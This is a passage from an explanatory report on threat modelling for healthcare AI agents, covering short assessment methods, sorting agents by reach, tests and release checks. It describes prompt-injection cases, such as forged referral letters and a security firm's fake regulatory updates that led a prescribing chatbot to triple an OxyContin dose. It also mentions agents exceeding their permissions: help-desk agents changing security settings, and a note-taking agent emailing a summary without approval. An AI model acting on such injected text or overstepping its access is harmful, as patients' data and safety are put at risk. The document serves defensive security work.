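A team may also skip threat modelling because it assumes a supplier has already done it. Thompson and colleagues' experts raised concerns about outside cloud providers in nine of their 24 device reviews. Many of the experts thought others in their field relied on these providers too much and assumed the cloud was "secure by default". Even a provider that protects its servers well may not control which records a customer's software is allowed to open.

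Open-source developers sometimes borrow safeguards in a similar way. Kaur, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Threat modeling is very formal, it’s very technical*, interviewed 25 of them. A few had built on a copy of someone else's project that already had a threat model. One assumed the earlier analysis was sound, while another checked it and added new threats. Some developers thought security was the responsibility of people outside the project, such as those who used their code.

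The clinic's team may skip threat modelling because they expect a leading commercial model's training to make it refuse hostile instructions. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) argues that many security failures in agents come from the software around the model, such as exposed credentials and excessive privileges. The paper promotes a scanner for such flaws, which gives Zhang and colleagues a reason to emphasise them, but the clinic's threats fit their description. A better model might obey fewer forged letters, but anyone who stole the assistant's access key could still open every record.

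According to *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), developers can place unfounded trust in code that LLMs write, and security is typically not their main objective. They may trust agents in the same way, though this is only a reasonable guess.

Even a careful buyer may struggle to check a supplier's work. Verreydt and colleagues' interviewees said that outside companies varied in how much security documentation they provided. If the EHR supplier sends the clinic a certificate but no diagram, the team can't tell whether anyone considered the risk of an agent reading letters from strangers.

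### Pilots that become products

A few of the developers Kaur and colleagues interviewed added security only once other people were using their project. One said, "there's no point building the most secure product if nobody uses it". When time is limited, this approach is sensible for a hobby project that holds nobody's data.

The reasoning fails for a pilot that uses real records. Suppose the clinic tries its assistant on the messages of 20 volunteers. The assistant handles fewer messages, but its account can still open all 20,000 records, so a hostile referral letter about one volunteer could do as much damage during the pilot as after launch.

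A pilot can also grow without anyone deciding that it has become a product. The clinic might go from 20 patients to 200 because the first month went well, and then to everyone because the clerks like it. Each step looks too small to need a new review. Verreydt and colleagues found that teams mostly did threat modelling once and rarely updated the results, so even a pilot with a threat model might go into full use with an outdated one.

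Nobody appears to have counted how many healthcare pilots take this path, but many could. TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* reports on a survey that Imprivata paid for, in which 44% of the healthcare leaders said their organisations were running pilots or similar trials of agents and 28% said they had already deployed them.

### Split ownership

At the clinic, the practice manager decides what the assistant is for, a developer writes its instructions, the EHR supplier creates its account, and another company trains the model. Each decision is ordinary, and the danger comes from how they combine. Nobody is responsible for examining the combination unless someone calls a meeting to do it.

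One interviewee in Verreydt and colleagues' study thought people assuming that another team had dealt with something was a bigger problem than teams drawing their diagrams differently. Others described teams that made decisions separately and overlooked what had gone before. Half of the experts in Thompson and colleagues' study wanted closer links between security and safety work. One called it dangerous that two groups met at set points without necessarily understanding each other.

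Neither study focused on machine-learning staff, so the claim that they and security staff leave gaps between their work depends more on observations like Nagaraja and Bahsi's that the two groups often work separately on defences against prompt injection. The claim is plausible for agents, because the people who choose a model may have no control over the account it uses.

Appointing someone to lead on AI may not stop agents from going into use without IT approval. In the Imprivata survey, 73% of leaders in organisations with a chief AI officer said this could happen, compared with 54% in organisations with a chief information officer. This may be because a separate AI office lets projects bypass the IT department, or because organisations with many agents are more likely to appoint a chief AI officer. The percentages alone don't show which explanation is right.

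### Too little time and skill

The best-documented reason is that teams lack time and skill. One Dutch interviewee said about supporting every development team, "we simply don't have the capacity for that yet". Teams were also reluctant to start without a security specialist present because they doubted they would recognise the threats.

The open-source developers had even less help, since only company-backed projects relied on security experts. Almost all the developers considered threats informally as they worked, but more than half had at least one project for which they did no threat modelling at all. Kaur and colleagues included only developers who thought about security at least sometimes or knew a threat-modelling method, so threat modelling is probably rarer among open-source developers as a whole.

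Some developers avoided structured methods such as STRIDE because they expected a lot of meetings and paperwork. Kaur and colleagues consider this partly a misconception, since a team can apply STRIDE quickly to one part of a system. A few developers objected, more convincingly, that a method adds work without much benefit if nobody on the team understands the threats it identifies. For example, a clinic manager who reads "elevation of privilege" on a checklist may not think of a patient asking for a neighbour's test results.

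A small share of long answers can inflate estimates of how long threat modelling takes. Security Compass' *The State of Security by Design and Threat Modeling in 2025* (2025) gives an average of just over 12 days per threat model. Security Compass, which sells software that automates the work, commissioned the survey of 130 people at North American companies with at least 500 developers. The survey divided threat modelling into five tasks and counted each answer of "weeks" as 15 days. Only 8% to 11% of respondents gave that answer for any one task, but these answers account for more than half of the average. For every task, most respondents said that it took less than a day.

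The same survey gives some reason to doubt that time is the main obstacle. Only 8% of respondents chose the time it takes as their biggest challenge with security and compliance requirements, while a quarter chose increased scope and 15% chose a lack of expertise. The survey covered large companies with security budgets, though, and a clinic with one part-time IT manager might well answer differently.

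Managers may not notice which systems lack a threat model. In Threat Modeling Connect's *2024-2025 State of Threat Modeling Report*, which covers more than 60 organisations, 52% of respondents had no regular reporting to management on threat modelling. IriusRisk, which sells a threat-modelling platform, supports the community behind the report, though the publisher calls the report independent of vendors. A reader commenting on Threat Modeling Connect's *The First-Ever State of Threat Modeling Report is Here* put the number of complete responses at 73 and suspected selection bias, because most participants seemed to be the community's own followers. The true share without regular reporting is probably higher, because organisations that do no threat modelling had little reason to answer more than 50 questions about it.

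### Healthcare agents are outpacing their governance

Several reports from 2026 describe healthcare organisations adopting agents faster than they can control them. Most of these reports are based on the Imprivata survey, which the research firm Vanson Bourne carried out. The headline figure of 72% counts organisations where agents go into use without formal IT approval, even if only occasionally, and is not the share of agents that lack approval.

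TechTarget reports that 37% of the leaders in the survey described their organisation's way of giving agents accounts and permissions as ad hoc or unapproved. Yet 86% were confident that they could see what their agents were doing, or soon would be able to, so at least 23% must have given both answers. Gliadkovskaya (2026), in *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval*, adds that only 17% considered their existing approach to identity sufficient.

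In March, six months before the survey appeared, Imprivata (2026) announced a product for controlling healthcare agents' access. The warning in *Healthcare's agentic AI boom is outpacing governance* (Hughes, 2026) that patients' safety could be at risk comes from Imprivata's chief medical and growth officer. The warning may be correct, but it isn't independent support for the survey.

Semperis, which sells identity security, paid for a second survey, in which Censuswide questioned 1,100 IT and security professionals in several industries. TechTarget's *Healthcare embraces AI while facing an identity security gap* reports that only 27% of the healthcare respondents were confident of a full recovery if an agent exposed an administrator's credentials. About 29% already used agents for security-related help-desk tickets, and another 60% planned to within a year.

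A help-desk agent can cause harm even though it sounds as harmless as an appointment assistant. Semperis warns that support agents often have too many permissions and may "helpfully" change security settings or lock whole teams out of their systems. Semperis also has a product to sell, but its warning follows from the agents' permissions and doesn't depend on the survey's percentages.

Neither set of results shows how many healthcare agents had a threat model. IT approval is weak evidence of one, because a department can approve an agent after checking only the contract and the price. The surveys support the claim that organisations are deploying agents before they have controls for them, but provide little evidence about which reason for skipping threat modelling matters most.

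### When skipping is reasonable

Security teams don't have time to threat model every system. According to Threat Modeling Connect, most companies produce between 10 and 100 threat models a year, whatever their size. A hospital with 400 applications that completed 50 a year would need eight years to cover them all once. At the Toreon average of 69 expert hours each, those 50 would occupy about two full-time specialists. Given this shortage, teams are right to choose the systems that look most dangerous, provided they judge the danger by the right facts.

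Many projects really are harmless. Suppose the clinic also wants an agent that answers questions about opening hours by searching its public website. The agent has no other tools, no memory and no access to records. The worst likely outcome is that a patient turns up when the clinic is closed. A full threat model would take days that the team could spend on the EHR account.

Working through a generic threat list would be especially wasteful here. The team would cross out memory poisoning, privilege compromise and most of OWASP's other threats, and might conclude that threat modelling consists only of dismissing irrelevant threats. One Dutch interviewee dreaded a tool that automatically opened ten thousand tickets. An open-source developer had seen people convince themselves that they were secure because they had ticked every box. A rigid procedure can hinder even experts, and one of Thompson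 and colleagues' participants complained that the process ruled out useful lines of inquiry.

Sceptical managers can also reasonably argue that the evidence for threat modelling is weak. One supporter interviewed by Verreydt and colleagues called its effectiveness "an article of faith" because nobody can really measure security. Interviewees did recall a case in which threat modelling during a purchase later prevented a ransomware attack, but one remembered success is a weak argument for adding another project to a long backlog.

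So the clinic's team could defend skipping the analysis for the opening-hours agent, but not for the message assistant. Neither agent gives medical advice, so the phrase the team relied on fits both, although the first can read one public website and the second can open 20,000 patients' records.

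## How much threat modelling is enough, and when must it be repeated?

The clinic can use a short threat-modelling method instead of a full one. Some take about half an hour, which is long enough to discover that an agent needs a longer analysis. Whichever method the team uses, it then has to turn the threats it finds into tests and review the threat model when the agent changes.

### Short methods

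Mozilla's *Rapid Risk Assessment* describes a 30-to-60-minute meeting between a risk analyst and the people responsible for a service. They list every kind of data the service can access, including data it doesn't store. They then imagine that all of it becomes public, that someone falsifies it, or that the service goes down, and rate the worst effect on reputation, productivity and finances. Mainstream news coverage, for example, gets the maximum rating. If any rating is high or maximum, the analyst proposes a fuller threat model and a penetration test. The clinic's team would probably drop the low-risk label within the first ten minutes, because they would have to write down "20,000 patients' records".

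To save time, Mozilla leaves out types of attacker and gives little attention to likelihood or existing protections. Its method also has no scale for harm to patients, so a dangerously late blood test that nobody reported could score low on all three existing scales. The method is for services in general and doesn't cover who can write the text a model reads. A clinic could add a patient-harm scale and a question about who can write that text without making the meeting much longer.

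MAESTRO's *Quickstart* is made for agents. The team spends five minutes on the system's purpose, users, data and regulations, five on sorting its parts into MAESTRO's layers, and five on trust boundaries. It then spends ten minutes picking threats from a checklist and five choosing two controls for each serious threat, one to prevent it and one to detect it. The checklist includes excessive agency, which all three methods in Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' comparison missed.

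The result is a list of 10 to 15 threats, which MAESTRO describes as a starting point and not a complete threat model. With less than a minute per threat, a team can name each one but can hardly trace its path through the design. MAESTRO's *Quick Reference* allows two to four hours for the same minimum version, which is more realistic for beginners.

An intake questionnaire takes less effort still and can cover every project. *Intake question catalog overview*, from an open-source project for US financial firms, describes three paths. The shortest has 13 questions and suits agents for personal use. According to *Intake questions*, a request moves to the next path if, for example, more people will use the agent or it can take actions. A sponsor and two of three reviewers, normally from security, privacy and compliance, then decide within three to five working days.

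The answers on the form come from someone who wants the project to go ahead. The number of users is also a poor guide to how much the agent can access, since an agent that only one clerk uses might still be able to open every record. The clinic should therefore check the form against the agent's real permissions before launch.

The *Quick Reference* also has five yes-or-no questions for choosing the depth of analysis, covering whether the system is critical or safety-related, handles confidential data, faces the public, works without human oversight, or contains several agents. The clinic message assistant handles confidential data, so it gets the full analysis of two to five days. A chatbot that answers from public leaflets gets one to two days simply because it faces the public, although MAESTRO's *Overview* calls the method likely overkill for the simplest systems. None of the questions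 covers what outsiders could reach through the chatbot.

### Sorting projects by reach

Five questions about an agent's reach would deal with this better:

1. Who can write to anything the agent reads?
2. Whose data can it read?
3. What can it change or send?
4. Does a person approve each action?
5. Can someone undo the action before it does harm?

This scheme combines ideas from Meta's Rule of Two and the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's digital-economy regulator. Nobody has validated the scheme. IMDA lists access to sensitive data, the power to change things, reversibility, autonomy and exposure to outside systems among the factors that affect risk.

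One of IMDA's case studies shows why the question about input matters. Dayos, an automation company, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step, but not by who might have written the request. It put password resets and access requests in the lowest tier because it considers them fully reversible. An agent handles these requests alone, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. But if an impostor obtains a password reset, the company can change the password again but can't recover any files the impostor copied in the meantime.

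The answers to the five questions lead to one of three levels of analysis:

- **Half an hour:** the agent reads only public information and cannot change or send anything.
- **Two to five days:** outsiders can write to something it reads and it can open several people's private data, or it can act without approval in ways nobody can undo in time.
- **Half a day:** everything else.

The table applies the scheme to three health agents. The prescription agent is Doctronic's system in Utah, as it will work once physicians stop reviewing each renewal.

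| Question | Leaflet chatbot | Clinic message assistant, original design | Prescription-renewal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write to its input? | Any visitor | Patients, other practices, forgers | Patients, through answers and photographs |
| Whose data can it read? | Nobody's | All 20,000 patients' | The prescription history of the patient who asks |
| What can it change or send? | Nothing | Any appointment, and confirmation emails | Prescriptions sent to a pharmacy |
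| Does a person approve? | There are no actions to approve | Replies yes, bookings no | No, unless the agent refers the case to a physician |
| Can someone undo it? | Not applicable | Bookings usually, leaked data never | Only until the patient takes the drug |
| Level by purpose | Medium: it gives health information | Low: it gives no medical advice | Low or high, depending on who describes it |
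| Level by reach | Half an hour | Two to five days | Two to five days |

Sorting by purpose puts the leaflet chatbot above the clinic's assistant, and sorting by reach reverses the order. The renewal agent's risk rating also depends on how its purpose is described. In the proposal attached to its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic suggests that routine refills are a "lower risk patient encounter" deserving lighter regulation. Someone who described the same agent as "software that prescribes drugs" would probably call it high risk.

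The renewal agent and the clinic's assistant need equally long analyses for different reasons. The renewal agent looks up one patient at a time, so its team should concentrate on false answers and altered photographs. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports a concern that patients with substance use disorders could manipulate the system to get medicines. The pilot excludes pain and ADHD drugs, which removes the most obvious targets.

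If the renewal agent's team answered only for the first stage, when physicians check every renewal, the agent would need half a day of analysis. But a team that already plans to remove approval should answer for the later stage. The clinic's assistant could also drop to half a day if it were redesigned to access one record at a time and control only that patient's bookings, because it would then meet neither condition for the longest analysis. This gives a manager who wants a quick review a reason to ask for an account with narrower access.

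The scheme is weakest where a system's words alone can do harm. A leaflet chatbot that misstates a dose might injure someone even if it has no access, so a clinician should check its answers separately. If the chatbot stores its conversations, it will also hold whatever visitors type about their symptoms, and half an hour of threat modelling is no longer enough. The scheme would have required the full analysis for the note-taking agent in Ontario, because that agent emailed its summary without approval, but this is a rough check based on one case chosen in hindsight.

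### From threats to tests

A threat model affects a release only if somebody checks that the protections work. Each threat needs a test, a pass condition written in advance, and an owner who can delay the launch if the test fails. The next table lists these for two threats to the clinic's redesigned assistant.

| | Threat 2: a patient asks for a neighbour's results | Threat 14: a son asks why his mother has so many appointments |
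|---|---|---|
| Protection | The EHR issues a key for one patient's record | The assistant's instructions tell it to refer the question to the patient |
| Test | Request all five invented patients' records from each of their five logins, directly and through conversations that falsely claim approval | Run 300 conversations in which an invented relative asks in different ways |
| Pass condition | The EHR refuses all 20 pairings with someone else's record and allows the five with the patient's own | No draft states or hints at a reason |
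| Owner | The developer responsible for the EHR connection | The practice manager |

The test for threat 2 adapts one that IMDA describes. Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, tested whether a property company's internal agent kept users within their permissions, using seven accounts and four areas of business data. The testers logged in with restricted accounts and asked increasingly indirect questions about forbidden areas. They then compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received, which can expose leaks that are hard to recognise from the restricted answers alone. The clinic's version also includes five requests that should succeed, because an assistant that refused everything would otherwise pass.

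The two tests need different amounts of repetition. The EHR's limit is ordinary software, so one direct request for each pairing is good evidence that it works. The protection against threat 14 depends on the model, so testing it takes many runs. If all 300 conversations are clean and roughly independent, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. With 500 such questions a year, the clerk could still have up to five revealing drafts to catch. If the clinic can't accept that, it needs a different design, such as hiding blood tests and past visits from the assistant when a relative writes.

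A pass condition should also cover what the agent does, not only what it says. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) describes how the security firm Mindgard fed fake regulatory updates to Doctronic's public chatbot, which then tripled the standard dose of the painkiller OxyContin. Doctronic replied that its programmes exclude controlled substances whatever appears in a conversation. Both could be right, because Mindgard tested what the chatbot said and Doctronic was describing what it would prescribe. For the Utah version, which Mindgard did not test, a suitable pass condition would be that no prescription for an excluded drug reaches a pharmacy. The team would need another pass condition for the medical summaries, since a false dose in a summary could mislead a doctor.

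### Changes that should reopen the model

The test results apply to the agent as it was when the team tested it. At least six kinds of change should prompt the team to revisit the threat model.

| Change | Example at the clinic | What to ask again |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | The assistant can request repeat prescriptions | What could each source of text make it do with this tool? |
| New data source | It can search a hospital's discharge letters | Who writes them, and whose data do they contain? |
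| New model version | The supplier replaces the model | Do all the tests that depend on the model still pass? |
| New memory feature | It keeps notes between conversations | Who can add to the notes, and who will see them? |
| New user group | Carers and other clinics get logins | Whose records may each group open? |
| Removal of human approval | Replies go out without the clerk | Which threats relied on the clerk to catch them? |

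Removing the approval step saves time but also removes a safeguard. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports five months of results from Doctronic's renewals. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians wanted more information in 9% of those. Without review, the same recommendations would have led to about 65 renewals per 1,000 requests that a physician would have held back, though many of those may have been harmless. In the same article, the health-policy scholar Michelle Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received.

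A new data source can make an agent safer for patients but more exposed to attackers. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the renewal pilot should require access to patients' existing EHRs. With the full record, the agent might notice a problem that the patient forgot to mention. It would also read text from many more authors and hold far more private data, which would change the answers to two of the five questions about reach. Adding documents to an existing source can also change an agent's behaviour. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) lists updates to a search index among the causes of such changes, along with altered settings and changes by suppliers.

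The clinic may not know when its model changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that suppliers can update a rented model without changing its version name or the address software uses to reach it. The paper cites an earlier study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. The newer answers often wrapped the code in formatting marks that stopped it from running, so the drop didn't necessarily mean worse programming. But a change of format alone can break software that expects the old one.

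*Recursive Governance* proposes that when the supplier releases a new version, the organisation should suspend the agent until it passes validation again, with no exceptions for agents in the two highest risk tiers. That would be safe but disruptive at a clinic, and it fails if the supplier doesn't announce the change. It would be more practical to have a contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of changes, and to run the most important tests every week.

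Not every change needs the full analysis again. IMDA suggests a light review for minor changes such as refined prompts, and a full governance review for new models or greater autonomy. But even a minor change can remove a safeguard. At the clinic, shortening the instructions might delete the sentence that protects the mother in threat 14. It is better to find the threats in the table whose safeguards rely on the part that is changing, and repeat their tests.

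### Checks in the release pipeline

Software teams run automated tests whenever a developer proposes a change, and some now check for threats at the same point. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026), a Cloud Security Alliance article, describes a scanner called TITO that reads the code, finds tools, memory and connections to models, and sorts the resulting threats by MAESTRO's layers. On a sample agent with five tools, it took about three seconds to map 169 data flows and identify nine threats. One path ran from a user's message through the model to commands on the server, with no check along the way.

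TITO can compare the threats before and after a proposed change, show the developer only the new ones, and block the change if any are serious enough. The comparison is essential because, according to Leath and Huang, every agent with access to tools has critical findings, so a rule that blocked all critical findings would block every such agent. But the comparison also lets through any threats that existed before the first scan, so the team still has to deal with those.

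The article gives no figures for missed threats or false alarms, and its writers have an interest in the approach, since Leath created TITO and Huang created MAESTRO. TITO covers only the first three of MAESTRO's seven layers. At the clinic, it would probably detect a new tool in the code, but probably not the EHR supplier widening the account's permissions or the practice manager telling the clerk to stop reading drafts.

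Comparing old and new versions of a permissions inventory can catch some of these changes. Dutta and Moharir made 33 changes to their inventories of open-source agents, such as adding tools, switching off logs and removing approvals. Their software identified all 33 because each one altered a field in the inventory. They say this does not show that the software can discover vulnerabilities in general. The comparison would also miss any change that nobody recorded, such as the clerk no longer reading drafts.

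The main objection to automatic checks is that they catch only threats somebody has already written down, since a scanner looks for known patterns and a test repeats a known attack. They are still useful because old flaws return when developers change things, and people are bad at repeating the same 300 test conversations every week. *SoK* (2026), a study of agents' attack surface, calls for automated attacks in the pipeline, with one component generating them and another judging the results. Such a system could find wordings and routes that nobody had listed. The unsolved problems listed in the paper include keeping the judge's criteria from leaking and measuring real progress while models and defences keep changing.

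The judge also needs a definition of harm. If its instructions don't list the reason for a patient's appointments as private, it will mark a kind and accurate answer that reveals the reason to her son as a success. So the clinic still needs people to search for new threats after each of the six changes, and perhaps once a year even if nothing seems to have changed.
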